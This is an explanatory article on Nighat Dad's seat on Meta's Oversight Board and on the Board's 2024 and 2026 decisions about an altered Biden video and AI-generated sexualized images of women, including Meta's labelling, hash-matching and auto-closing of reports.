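# Nighat Dad and the Meta Oversight Board's decisions on AI-manipulated media

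## Nighat Dad's seat on the Oversight Board and how the Board decides

Nighat Dad is a Pakistani lawyer and digital rights activist who founded the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), a non-profit that works on online harassment, data protection and free speech in Pakistan. In May 2020 she became one of the first members of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds the Board, but the Board runs separately from the company and can overrule Meta on the posts it reviews.

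In 2024 the Board issued two decisions on manipulated media, meaning video, audio or images that someone has altered or generated so that they can pass as authentic. One concerned a re-edited clip of Joe Biden, then president of the United States. The other concerned AI-generated nude images of two public figures, one Indian and one American. Dad had by then spent more than a decade working with women who face abuse online, but it is hard to establish whether she influenced either ruling because the Board's members decide in private and publish as one body.

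### Dad's work and her appointment

Dad set up DRF in 2013. As a practising lawyer, she had met many women who faced harassment online and had found no law that dealt with it, she said in an interview, the AHA Foundation's *Pakistani lawyer, digital rights activist, and member of Facebook’s Content Oversight Board* (2023). DRF runs what she calls the region's first dedicated helpline for online harassment. The helpline is free, and most of its callers are women. It offers legal advice as well as support, according to the World Economic Forum's *Nighat Dad*. Dad has also sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nighat Dad*. She was still DRF's executive director in November 2026, according to the Digital Rights Foundation's newsletter *October 2026* (2026), which describes her sessions at the Mozilla Festival in Spain.

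Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the Board's first 20 members on 6 May 2020. They included a former Danish prime minister, a Nobel peace laureate, jurists, journalists and human rights activists. Dad wrote on Twitter that she had joined because she believed in the "power, influence & independence" the Board would have over complex decisions, which she thought essential for human rights, women's rights and freedom of expression. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried her statement the next day in *Digital rights activist Nighat Dad part of Facebook's 'supreme court' for content* (2020).

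Members may serve up to three three-year terms, so a founding member who serves without a break would reach the limit in 2029. According to Carozza and San Martín's *Oversight Board Leadership Update*, two of the founding co-chairs are now on their third and final terms. The Oversight Board's membership page, *Get to Know Our Board Members*, listed Dad among 20 members in April 2026. If her terms ran from the 2020 announcement, her second ended a month later. Renewal is close to automatic for members who want to stay and have fulfilled their contracts, so she was probably still a member at the end of 2026, though the April listing is too early to confirm this.

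In the AHA Foundation interview, Dad said she was proudest of having pushed Meta, which she called "a bit of a black box", towards more transparency, and she thought the Board had made the most progress there. She said a handful of executives in Silicon Valley had handled content moderation until recently. She was leading the Board's work on gender, one of its seven strategic priorities, and mentioned a case about the harassment of minority women in India, in which the Board had to weigh the risk of spreading hatred against the benefit of raising awareness of it.

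Her view of free expression comes from the same experience. She argued that women are often the first to suffer from curbs on speech, citing broad "morality" rules that authorities use to block material on reproductive health and criminal defamation laws that have silenced women who spoke about harassment. She also pointed to Myanmar, where hate speech had led to real harm, and rejected the idea that one must choose between safety and free speech. When assessing a post, she would consider the local context, the poster's intent and whether the post could cause immediate harm offline. She gave this interview a year before the Biden decision and did not discuss altered media in it.

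### From an appeal to a ruling

The Board's charter sets out its powers, and its bylaws set out its procedure. The Oversight Board (2023) published the present version of the charter a year before the Biden decision. The bylaws, from the Oversight Board (2025), are newer than both 2024 decisions, so small details may have differed then.

After exhausting Meta's own appeals, the person who posted the content or someone who reported it has 15 days from Meta's final decision to apply to the Board. Meta can also refer cases, and commits to referring those that are both significant and difficult. The Board cannot review private messages, anything on WhatsApp, or certain unlawful posts where a ruling to allow them could bring criminal liability or government action against Meta.

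A committee of members chooses cases by majority vote, and a majority of the full Board can override it. The committee selects few cases. Michael McConnell, one of the first co-chairs, told reporters in 2020 that the Board could not consider every appeal and would favour cases that set precedents, according to Dawn. The Board has issued more than 200 rulings in roughly five years, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026), which cites the technology site Engadget.

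Once the committee has chosen a case, the Board posts a description of it and invites public comments for two weeks, according to an early Board briefing. Staff assign the case to a panel of five members, at random as far as availability and eligibility allow, with at least one from the region the post mainly affects. The panel receives a statement from the user, a history of the case and Meta's reasons for what it did. It can ask Meta further questions, which Meta may decline to answer if it considers the information unnecessary or impossible to supply, or if it sees a legal, privacy or safety problem. The panel can also consult outside experts and ask advocacy groups for briefs.

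The five panel members then deliberate in private, and all of them must vote. They try to reach consensus. If they can't, a majority decides, and the written draft includes any dissenting view. The draft goes to the whole Board, and any member may comment on it. If a majority of the Board wants the case reviewed again, a new panel takes it over. Otherwise the Board ratifies the draft and publishes it. Meta sees the text before publication only to check that it reveals no personal information, and cannot edit the substance.

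Selecting a case can take 90 days, and the Board aims to decide within 90 days of announcing it. The clip in the Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) was posted in May 2023, and the Board ruled in February 2024. Two faster procedures skip the full Board's vote. Urgent cases can get an expedited review, which takes at most 30 days. Cases where Meta has already admitted its mistake and reversed its decision can get a summary decision.

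### What Meta must do and what it may decline

The Board can uphold or overturn Meta's decision on a post, and that ruling is binding unless carrying it out would break the law. Meta has seven days to comply. It must also look for identical posts in a parallel context and treat them the same way, if it has the technical and operational capacity.

The Board may attach recommendations to a ruling, advising Meta on how to write or enforce its rules. Meta may also ask for such advice outside any case, in what the Board calls a policy advisory opinion. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days, but it does not have to agree. The difference between rulings and recommendations matters for altered media. In the Biden case, the Board let Meta's decision stand, so the ruling changed nothing on the platform, and everything the Board wanted from Meta was in the recommendations.

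Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by December 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Meta is free to refuse the Board's recommendations, but it has implemented about 75% of them, according to *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, an article in the trade publication MediaPost. That percentage counts a clarified sentence the same as a rewritten policy, so it is a poor guide to how far Meta acts on the recommendations it would find most burdensome.

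### The three-part test

The Board measures Meta's decisions against the company's published rules, the Community Standards, and against human rights law. For human rights law, it relies on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the UN treaty that protects freedom of expression. The treaty binds only states, but Meta adopted a policy in 2021 that commits it to the UN's voluntary guiding principles for business, and the Board holds Meta to that commitment.

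Article 19 allows a limit on speech only if the limit passes three tests, and the Oversight Board's reasoning about the Biden clip illustrates each one. First, the rule must be clear and accessible. Meta had published its rule on manipulated media in two places with different wording, which the Board saw as a problem of legality. Second, the rule must serve a legitimate aim, such as protecting people's right to vote. Third, the limit must be necessary and proportionate, so Meta should not remove an altered video if a label telling viewers about the alteration would prevent the harm.

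Most of the argument in altered-media cases is about the last part of the test, whether removal is necessary and proportionate. Removal and labelling can serve the same aim, so the Board has to judge how much harm the content would still cause with a label.

### What can be attributed to Dad

The Oversight Board makes its members' names public, but not which five sat on a given case or how they voted. The reasons given in its charter are the members' safety and independent judgment. A majority can decide a case, so a published ruling may not match every member's view. Dissents are unsigned.

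The rule about regional members does not show whether Dad sat on a particular panel. In a case about an Indian public figure, the panel needs someone from Central and South Asia, but both Dad and Sudhir Krishnaswamy, an Indian law professor on the Oversight Board's list, would qualify. Dad cannot settle the question herself, because members must keep deliberations confidential, speak about decisions only through joint statements, and pass press requests about the Board's work to its executive director. Her interviews are good evidence of what she thinks about online abuse and free speech, but not of how she voted.

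DRF also regularly answers the Board's calls for public comment. The Digital Rights Foundation's *DRF Submissions* page lists eight comments, in cases ranging from British drill music to a political dispute before the Turkish elections. Each comment states DRF's position, which the panel may adopt or ignore, as with any other submission.

The code of conduct in the Oversight Board's bylaws has a provision on conflicts of interest that closely fits Dad's situation. A member who works for an advocacy organisation that regularly comments on Meta's policies must disclose the job, and must recuse herself "when appropriate" from matters that relate to the organisation's interests or positions. The job does not automatically disqualify her from the Board. The code leaves open whether a comment from DRF is enough to require Dad to step aside. Any member with a conflict of interest must withdraw from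 the case at once, whether she identifies the conflict herself or the director or co-chairs do. If the director thinks a conflict is too slight to require withdrawal, staff keep a note of it.

The Board generally does not name members who took no part in a decision, so the public record of the two 2024 cases does not show whether Dad sat on either panel, joined only in the full Board's review, or stood aside. The lack of a recusal notice is not evidence either way, because the Board does not normally publish them.

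### The dispute over the Board's independence

The main objection to the Board is that Meta, the company it judges, pays for it and can reject its advice. Meta funds the trust that finances the Board and appoints the trustees, who approve the budget and formally appoint the members. Meta and the first co-chairs jointly chose the other members, including Dad.

The Board responds that these legal arrangements keep it at a distance from Meta. It states that members have contracts with the Board and are not Meta employees, that Meta cannot remove them, and that Meta has had no part in choosing new members since April 2023. Meta makes much the same case and adds that the Board reaches its own decisions even when Meta disagrees. Under the charter, members' pay cannot depend on how they rule. According to the Oversight Board's *HOW WE ARE GOVERNED*, the trustees have no role in cases and include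 a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, co-chair Paolo Carozza points to the irrevocable trust that holds Meta's money and to a level of outside scrutiny that other companies have not accepted.

These protections are much stronger for individual rulings than for the Board's future. Meta cannot take back what it has already paid into the irrevocable trust, but it decides whether to pay more. Tolomia reports that Meta put in $130 million at the start and had given over $280 million by May 2026, including a 2024 commitment of at least $30 million a year for three years. MediaPost, citing Reuters, puts the latest addition, which is meant to fund the Board through 2028, at $13 million. If that sum is for 2028 alone, it is less than half the earlier yearly minimum.

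*Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, cites sources who said that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, might end it after 2028, and had been referring fewer cases. A Board spokesperson responded to such reports by saying that the Board was discussing its future with Meta, that no decision had been made, and that its mandate was unchanged.

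The Board has so far spoken out despite its financial dependence on Meta. In April 2025 it sharply criticised the company for rolling back fact-checking in the United States and loosening its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. In October 2026, with funding beyond 2028 still unsettled, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a public statement on election integrity, prompted by Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and by elections in Brazil and elsewhere.

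## The altered video of President Biden

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of Joe Biden, edited from real footage. According to the Oversight Board's announcement of the case, the footage dates from 29 October 2022, when Biden voted early in the midterm elections. He exchanged "I Voted" stickers with his adult granddaughter, a first-time voter. He placed hers above her chest, where she had told him to put it, and kissed her on the cheek. The clip loops the moment when his hand touches her chest, so that he seems to be touching her inappropriately. A sexual lyric plays over the footage. The caption called Biden "a sick pedophile" and described his voters as "mentally unwell".

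The post had fewer than 30 views and no comments or shares, although other posts with the same looped video had gone viral that January. The small audience hardly mattered, because the Oversight Board took the case to examine whether Meta's rule on manipulated media dealt with the harms of altered content without suppressing political speech.

### How the post stayed up

A second user reported the post as hate speech. Meta automatically closed the report without review. The user appealed, and a human reviewer decided that the post broke no rule. The user then appealed to the Board, calling the video "blatantly manipulated". The person who had posted it declined to send the Board a statement.

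Meta explained on its page about the Oversight Board case why it had left the post up. Its hate speech rule covers attacks on people for a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or sex, and the caption attacked Biden as an individual. Its bullying rule allows criminal allegations against adults, even contemptuous ones. Meta read "sick pedophile" as such an allegation, so the remaining question was whether the post broke its rule on manipulated media.

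Fact-checking had not caught the post either. Independent fact-checkers who work with Meta had rated many other posts containing the same video. When they rate a post "altered", Meta covers it with a warning screen and shows it lower in users' feeds. But the fact-checkers had rated those posts as a whole, captions included, so Meta did not apply the ratings to posts that had the same video with a different caption. Meta was cautious because people sometimes share an altered video to discuss whether it is authentic, and a warning might not suit their posts. The fact-checkers had not looked at the Biden post because Meta's ranking system puts viral content first, which the Board thought reasonable.

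### Meta's 2020 rule

Meta wrote its manipulated media rule in 2020, when realistic AI-generated content was rare and the main worry was video. Under this rule, Meta removed a post only if it met all four of these conditions:

| Condition | The Biden clip |
|---|---|
| The content is a video | Met |
| Someone made or altered it with AI | Not met: the loop came from ordinary editing |
| It makes a person appear to say words they did not say | Not met: it misrepresents an action |
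| The alteration is not apparent and would probably mislead an average person | Not met, in the majority's view; a minority thought the clip could still mislead |

The clip clearly failed two of the conditions, so the rule did not apply. Members disagreed only about the last condition, whether the video was likely to mislead. To judge this, Meta looks for visible signs of editing, such as odd pixelation when a head turns or lips out of sync with the sound, and for a disclaimer in the caption. It assumes that clear parody and impossible scenes, such as a person surfing on the moon, will not mislead anyone. The majority thought that users could easily see the Biden footage looping back and forth. They accepted that the video might still mislead people about what had happened, but they did not think it did so by hiding an alteration.

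On 5 February 2024 the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the post up. Katie Paul of Reuters reported in *Meta oversight board calls company’s deepfake rule ‘incoherent’* that this was the Board's first ruling on the manipulated media rule.

### Why the Board called the rule incoherent

The Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the post up, finding it consistent with the rule as written and with the company's human rights commitments. But it thought the rule was a bad one because its conditions had little to do with harm. Under the rule, Meta would remove a convincing AI video of Biden confessing to a crime. It would leave up an equally convincing AI video of him committing the crime, a confession spliced together on a phone, or an audio recording of a cloned voice confessing.

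Meta told the Board that when it introduced the rule, it had considered videos of speech the most misleading kind and the easiest to detect reliably. The Board doubted that this was still true, since tools for altering other kinds of footage had improved and spread. It also saw no reason to leave out audio, which can give listeners fewer clues that it is fake. Co-chair Michael McConnell said in the Board's press release that this was perhaps the most worrying gap, because people were already using fake audio to mislead voters around the world.

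The Board also objected to the condition about AI. Most phones can edit video, and the experts it consulted broadly agreed that edits made without AI were still more common than AI fakes and not necessarily less misleading. It was also not technically feasible, at Meta's scale, to separate AI-altered content from everything else. The Board therefore wanted Meta to treat deepfakes, in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, the same way as cheap fakes like the Biden clip, which are made with ordinary editing.

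The Board found more problems when it applied the three-part test. On clarity, Meta had published two versions of its rule, on a separate page and in the misinformation section of the Community Standards, without linking them. The separate page seemed to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it banned videos likely to convince people that they *were* the product of AI, presumably the opposite of what Meta meant. According to the same page, Meta needed additional context to enforce the rule. The Board knew from earlier cases that this wording usually means that only specialist teams apply a rule, not the reviewers who handle most reports, and it asked Meta to tell the public whether that was true here.

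Meta had said little about its legitimate aim except that altered media could mislead people. The Board held that preventing people from being misled is not in itself a good enough reason to restrict speech. Political opponents often disagree about whether a claim is misleading or accurate, and people also alter media for satire. Meta had added that, according to experts, further discussion often cannot correct false beliefs about manipulated media, but it gave no evidence. Protecting the right to vote would be a stronger justification, as long as Meta named that aim and kept its measures proportionate.

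The Board received 49 public comments on the case, two of them from Central and South Asia. It cited a comment from Dad's organisation, DRF (PC-18035), alongside two others as examples of the wide range of views on how manipulated media affect public trust and political life. The Board did not quote DRF's comment or attribute any of its reasoning to it, so the citation is weak evidence that DRF influenced the outcome.

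The Board preferred labels to removal in most cases on grounds of necessity and proportionality. Removing a post can breed distrust and lead to accusations of a cover-up. Meta will also sometimes misjudge what is misleading, and a mistaken label harms the speaker less than a mistaken removal. Meta can use a label to tell viewers that a video is altered while taking no position on its message. It would still remove false information about how to vote under a separate rule. This case for labels depends on the harm coming from a false belief. Labels are therefore not enough for sexual deepfakes, which can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows they are fake.

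### The minority's case for removal

Some members wanted Meta to take the post down even under its existing rules. They thought the clip fell within the spirit of the manipulated media rule because it could still mislead an average user. This reading departs far from the rule's text, which covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said. The clip met neither condition.

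The minority made a better argument about the caption. Meta's bullying rule allows people to accuse a public figure of a crime, and the majority thought that "sick pedophile" was such an accusation. The minority replied that because someone had altered the footage to present false evidence for the accusation, the post was a malicious personal attack, which the rule forbids.

The minority also disagreed with the majority about human rights, arguing that a false video which people might mistake for evidence of a serious crime is not protected speech, defames its target and directly harms the integrity of elections. They believed that nothing short of removal would prevent these harms. The majority gave more weight to human rights law's protection of political speech, which extends to deeply offensive remarks, insults to public figures and mistaken opinions.

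The majority relied heavily on the loop being obvious, and this is the weakest part of their reasoning. A viewer can notice that the footage repeats and still believe that Biden groped his granddaughter, because the contact was real and the edit hides the reason for it. A label that reads only "altered" does not solve this problem, because it does not tell the viewer about the sticker. But a post with 30 views could hardly harm an election by itself, and a rule broad enough to remove it would probably also remove a lot of crude political mockery.

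### The recommendations and Meta's answer

The Board made three recommendations. It asked Meta to:

1. extend the rule to audio, to things people did not do as well as words they did not say, and to media altered by any method;
2. define in a single policy the harms it wants to prevent, beyond people being misled, such as interference with the right to vote;
3. stop removing manipulated media that breaks no other rule, and instead add a label saying that the content is significantly altered and may mislead.

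The Board wanted Meta to attach the label to the video or audio itself and to every identical copy. That would have closed the gap that left the Biden post uncovered, because the label would have stayed on the video whatever the caption said.

The Board left photographs out of the first recommendation, although it thought the rule should cover them in principle. Adding them could greatly expand the rule and make it harder to enforce consistently. If Meta then labelled only a small share of altered images, people might wrongly trust the rest. During an earlier inquiry into COVID-19 misinformation, Meta had also shown the Board evidence that labels become less effective over time, possibly because people see too many of them. The Board encouraged Meta to study the effects of altered photographs and to extend the rule to them later if Meta could enforce it well.

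Meta replied to the Oversight Board in April 2024 and marked all three recommendations "Implementing in Full". It said that from May it would put a "Made with AI" label on video, audio and images when it detected industry-standard signals of AI or users disclosed that they had used it. Meta included images from the start, despite the Board's caution about photographs. In July it would stop removing videos solely because of the 2020 rule. It left two months between the changes so that people could get used to disclosing AI content.

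Meta also described a more prominent "high-risk" label for digitally created or altered media that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter. It had added the label to its misinformation rules in February 2024, the month of the Board's decision. The people it consulted had strongly supported such a label.

Meta's own research also influenced the new policy. The company had begun reviewing the 2020 rule in spring 2023, months before the Board announced the case, and had consulted more than 120 stakeholders in 34 countries. It had also surveyed over 23,000 people in 13 countries, of whom 82% favoured warning labels on AI-generated content that shows people saying things they did not say. Like the old rule, the survey question covered only AI-generated speech, so the result reveals little about what the public wants done with cheap fakes or with fakes of someone's actions, and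 the Biden clip was both.

In *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, its statement on Meta's reply, the Oversight Board welcomed the company's promise to carry out all three changes and said it would monitor the results.

"In full" overstated what Meta had done. Meta attaches the "Made with AI" label only when it finds signals of AI or the user admits to using it, so the looped Biden clip would not have received one. The high-risk label can cover media altered by any method, but Meta said only that it "may" apply it, and it would have had little reason to do so for a post with 30 views. In response to the second recommendation, Meta moved its approach into one section of the Community Standards, but the harm it named there for altered media was still deception of the public, now limited to important matters. Meta also did not specifically promise to label every identical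 copy. In a later case about an audio clip from Iraqi Kurdistan, the Oversight Board found that Meta had labelled some posts with the audio but not the one under review.

### The new label and Meta's figures

Meta soon had to rename the "Made with AI" label. It explained why in a case study for the Partnership on AI, a forum where companies and outside experts work on common standards for AI media. According to *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta had been putting the label on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many of the people who had made it. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which covers both AI-edited and AI-generated content. The new wording is fairer to someone who has retouched a photograph, but it is further from the label the Board had recommended, which would warn viewers that the content is significantly altered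 and may mislead them.

The Board had also asked for data on how many times Meta applied the new labels in the first 90 days. Since the labels launched in May 2024, that period would have ended in August. The figures in Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) instead cover 1 to 29 October 2024 and include only content on which at least one user saw or clicked the label. During that time, users saw the label on over 360 million pieces of content on Facebook, over 330 million on Instagram and over 730,000 on Threads.

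The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) presents the Facebook and Instagram figures as a success, under the heading "Fewer Burdens on Speech", and as evidence that labelling offers an alternative to removal. But most of this content was probably never at risk of removal, because the 2020 rule covered only deceptive AI videos of people speaking. To show that the change protected speech, Meta would have to report how many posts it would have removed under the old rule, and the figures do not include that number.

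Few people clicked on the labels to learn more. On Facebook, Meta counted over 380 billion label views and 26 million clicks or similar actions, about seven per 100,000 views. The rate on Instagram was about six. People can read a label without clicking on it, so these rates do not show that users ignored the labels, but they also give no reason to dismiss the Board's worry about over-exposure. Meta gave no separate count for the high-risk label, the only one of its new labels that could have applied to the Biden clip.

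## The AI-generated nude images of two public figures

On 25 July 2024, less than six months after the Biden decision, the Board ruled on AI-generated nude images of two public figures, one Indian and one American, whom it did not name. It decided that Meta had to remove both images from its platforms, although it had favoured labels over removal for misleading political videos.

The Indian image appeared on an Instagram account that described itself as sharing only AI-generated images of Indian women. According to the Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), it showed a nude woman from behind with her face visible, alongside a similar picture of her in beachwear that was probably the source. A user reported it for pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically, and the same thing happened to the user's appeal.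 Meta removed the image only after the user appealed to the Board and the Board took the case. Meta later disabled the account.

The American image showed a nude woman being groped. A user posted it in a Facebook group for AI creations, with the public figure's name in the caption, and Meta's system removed it automatically. Meta's specialists had already found that an identical image, posted earlier by someone else, broke the rules. The user appealed, saying they meant to entertain people, not harass anyone. As in the other case, Meta's system closed the appeal without human review, and the user then turned to the Board.

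### Why only one image was in the bank

Meta caught the American image with a Media Matching Service (MMS) bank, a database of images that reviewers have already found to break the rules. When Meta's staff add an image to the bank, software converts it into a hash, a string of data that works like a fingerprint. The system can then recognise copies and remove them without another human review.

Many images that break the rules never go into a bank. Meta told the Oversight Board that its internal teams must generally approve each request, because banking is a powerful tool that can lead to wrongful removals. Meta had banked the American image because media reports showed it was spreading. It had seen no such reports about the Indian image, and banked it only after the Board asked why it hadn't.

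The Board pointed out that this reliance on the press would not help most victims, since journalists rarely report on fake nudes of private individuals. Those victims would have to put up with the images or search for and report every copy.

Dad's organisation, DRF, had complained before the Board ruled that Meta treated the two women unequally. In DRF's public comment on the two cases, Afzaal and Tariq (2024) suggested that Meta might have acted faster for the American woman because of differences in ethnicity and identity. The Board's account supports the complaint of unequal treatment more than this explanation. No reviewer had looked at the Indian report, and Meta added the American image to its media-matching bank because of press coverage. But relying on press coverage can still protect women in some countries better than in others, whatever anyone at Meta intended.

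Afzaal and Tariq also argued that banks are "highly ineffective" against new deepfakes because they can match only known images. The Board cited DRF on this limit but concluded, more mildly, that banks can be only one tool among several. It had also heard from the RATI Foundation, an Indian organisation that helps victims of sexual violence and often sees many copies of the same video. A bank helps against those copies, but it can't stop someone generating a new image of the same woman.

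Meta did not give users a strike, the penalty it records against an account, for posts matched by the bank that caught the American image. It had worried about punishing people by mistake. The Board asked Meta to reconsider because users could by then appeal in some circumstances, but acknowledged that people sometimes share such images without knowing they are fake.

### Reports that nobody reads

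Meta told the Oversight Board that its system could automatically close a report if its technology had not detected a high likelihood of a violation and nobody had reviewed the report within 48 hours. This applied to every type of violation except child sexual abuse material. A woman who reports a fake nude of herself could therefore go through both a report and an appeal without anyone at Meta looking at the image. Users may not know that reports can be closed this way.

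The Board thought even a 48-hour wait could be harmful, and it discussed exempting sexual deepfakes and real intimate images from auto-closing. It made no recommendation because it did not know enough about how Meta used auto-closing across its policies. This was a serious omission, since the Indian image had stayed up because of auto-closing. The Board could have asked for an exemption for sexual images without settling how Meta should handle other reports.

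The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate imagery, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of notification, and India requires removal within 24 hours of a complaint. If a report counts as valid notice under those laws, Meta would miss both deadlines by closing it without review after 48 hours.

### Why a label would not be enough

The Oversight Board attributed the harm to people sharing and viewing the images, not only to their being misled about whether the images were authentic. The Indian image was posted with hashtags marking it as AI-generated, and the American one was posted in a group for AI images, so viewers would have learned almost nothing new from a label.

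The Digital Rights Foundation's later comment to the Board, *Board to Address Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation* (2026), describes deepfakes that showed popular Pakistani actors kissing. According to a caller to the foundation's helpline, one actor's brother said that the family knew the pictures were fake, but that he would kill her if anyone else saw them. In 2024, the Board had mentioned a similar danger in Pakistan's Kohistan region, where an 18-year-old woman's father and uncle had reportedly shot her dead after an altered photograph of her with a man went viral.

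Under the three-part test, the Board found that removal served a legitimate aim because it protected the rights to health, privacy and freedom from discrimination. It relied on evidence that nearly all the targets are women. In 2019 the company Deeptrace analysed 15,000 deepfake videos and found that 96% were pornographic. Of those, 99% put the faces of female celebrities onto the bodies of porn performers. The Board concluded that no measure short of removal would protect the women shown. Little weighed against removal, as Meta had judged that both posts had minimal creative value.

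### What was wrong with Meta's rule

Meta removed both images under its bullying and harassment policy, which banned "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings." The American image also broke the nudity policy because it showed someone squeezing a woman's breast. The Indian image did not break the nudity policy, which banned fully nude buttocks only in close-up. The Oversight Board noted that a similar image without clear signs of AI would have stayed up.

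The Board thought that the two people who posted these images should have understood the ban, but that most users would not. By "derogatory", Meta meant that the person shown would probably not want the image, so "non-consensual" would be clearer. "Photoshop" suggests editing by hand, but people now make many of these images with generative AI. Afzaal and Tariq had also questioned the word "derogatory", asking whether Meta would leave up a sexualized AI image without a derogatory element.

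The Board also thought the ban was in the wrong policy. The RATI Foundation regularly helps victims get AI-generated sexual images removed from Meta's platforms, yet it had never heard of this ban or reported such an image as bullying. People who post these images often want to build an audience, earn money or send users to pornographic sites, and may not intend to harass the woman. The Board therefore wanted Meta to move the ban to its policy on adult sexual exploitation, which already covers non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning real intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown.

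Meta objected that the two rules work differently. To remove an image as non-consensual intimate imagery, it needs a signal that the person did not consent, such as a vengeful caption, a media report of a leak or a complaint from the person shown. It needs no such signal to remove a sexualized fake. The Board replied that Meta could solve this by treating evidence of AI or other manipulation as a signal in itself. Meta already presumed that people did not want sexualized fakes of themselves, so the change would extend an existing assumption. The Board accepted that Meta would occasionally remove an image made with consent.

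The Board also considered a much broader presumption, under which Meta would treat all intimate imagery, real or fake, as non-consensual. It rejected it because Meta would probably remove a lot of legitimate content and its automated tools could not apply the rule properly. In earlier cases, the Board had seen Meta wrongly remove images about breast cancer and other permitted nudity. Unlike nudity alone, evidence of manipulation gives Meta a specific reason to doubt consent.

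### The four recommendations

Meta's *Explicit AI Images Bundle* (2024) contains the company's September 2024 answers to the Board's four recommendations. The table's last column combines the progress Meta reported for the second half of 2025 with the current text of its rules.

| Recommendation | Meta's answer in 2024 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Move the ban to the adult sexual exploitation policy | Assessing feasibility, but did not expect to move it | Meta considers this partly implemented and complete; the ban has not moved |
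| Replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual" | Assessing feasibility, but did not expect to replace the word | Meta considers this in progress; the word remains |
| Replace "photoshop" with a broader term | Implementing in full | The current rule refers to "digitally created/altered content" |
| Treat evidence of AI or manipulation as a signal of non-consent, even for commercial images or those from a non-private setting | Assessing feasibility | Meta considers this partly implemented and complete; AI is still not a signal |

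Meta gave some reasonable grounds for keeping the ban where it was. Penalties for sexual exploitation are stricter, and some political commentary is sexualized without exploiting anyone. The ban also covers drawings, so a crude cartoon of a politician might count as such commentary, but a realistic nude hardly would. Meta also argued that the word "non-consensual" could narrow the ban if reviewers had to look for proof. This objection would matter much less if Meta accepted AI manipulation as proof, so the recommendations work best together.

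Only the change to "photoshop" closely follows what the Board asked for. It appears in the current text of Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy. The Board still listed it as outstanding in June 2026, so Meta probably made the change after that.

In October 2025 Meta added AI-generated images to its definition of non-consensual intimate imagery, but it did not change the signals of non-consent. The Board had also asked Meta to waive the condition about where an image came from. In 2024 that condition required an image to be "non-commercial or produced in a private setting". Meta's current policy, *Adult Sexual Exploitation*, replaces "or" with "and". Read literally, this makes the condition harder to meet, and the condition makes little sense for AI-generated images, which were not taken in any setting.

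### A woman who was not a public figure

The Board returned to the subject on 23 June 2026 with a case about a private individual. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a form-fitting dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, Meta's software flagged the post the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but nobody reviewed it. Two users then reported the post and one appealed, but again nobody at Meta reviewed it.

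The user who appealed told the Board the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend without her consent. The friend had already closed her account, but the person behind the video kept making sexualized content with her image. When the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists decided the video broke no rule and restricted it to adults. Meta said it had no indication that the woman was "a real person", because she had not reported the video herself.

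Two of Meta's rules could have applied to the video, but neither did. The ban on sexualized fakes requires no proof of non-consent, but Meta thought the woman was not undressed enough and her poses were not suggestive enough for it to apply. The rule on non-consensual intimate imagery has a broader definition of near nudity, which includes lingerie in a private setting, but requires a signal of non-consent. Meta told the Oversight Board that a report from the woman would have been enough for removal.

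The Board overturned Meta's decision and found that the video met every condition for NCII. It held that AI-generated impersonation of this kind is non-consensual by default. It also concluded that the only effective way for private individuals to establish that they had not consented was to report the content themselves. The press is unlikely to cover them, and a police complaint depends on an institution deciding to act. Meta generally does not accept reports from friends because it cannot reliably check whether they have permission to act for the person shown.

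The Oversight Board made three new recommendations. It asked Meta to:

- treat context showing that content is an AI-generated sexualized impersonation of a real person as a signal of non-consent;
- let users name trusted friends, relatives or associates who can report NCII for them;
- add AI-generated sexualized impersonation as a separate category in its reporting and appeal forms worldwide.

Meta already had a specialised form with an option for deepfakes, but only residents of Texas and Florida could use it. The Board also repeated its 2024 requests to replace the words "derogatory" and "photoshop", and an earlier call for content credentials, which record how a file was made. It considered letting people register their faces so that Meta could search for fakes of them, but rejected the idea because of the risks facial recognition poses to privacy and marginalised groups.

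The proposed signal is narrower than the one the Board had wanted in 2024, which was AI generation in general. The Board still preferred the broader signal, but Meta had not accepted it, so the Board asked for this one as a minimum. Reviewers would look for evidence of impersonation in captions, comments and page titles. If they found none and the poster had disclosed the use of AI, they might conclude that the woman did not exist.

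Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), updated in September, lists all three recommendations as "assessing feasibility". That status overstates the new signal's prospects, because Meta also wrote that it did not believe the signal was workable under its NCII rule. It argued that people sometimes share AI images of themselves in an affirming way, and that an age limit would be a more proportionate response to those images. Meta was still looking for a way to verify trusted contacts at scale, and would consider the new reporting category alongside other changes.

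Meta also pointed to StopNCII.org, a service that lets adults create hashes of intimate images, real or AI-generated, so that platforms can find copies. This spares victims from reporting each copy, but someone must know about an image before they can hash it.

### Should Meta presume non-consent?

In its February 2026 comment on the case, the Digital Rights Foundation asked platforms to presume that private individuals have not consented to suggestive or explicit images when there are credible signals of impersonation or AI manipulation. It also asked platforms to have humans review such cases quickly, stop closing them automatically, and pause distribution until the review is over.

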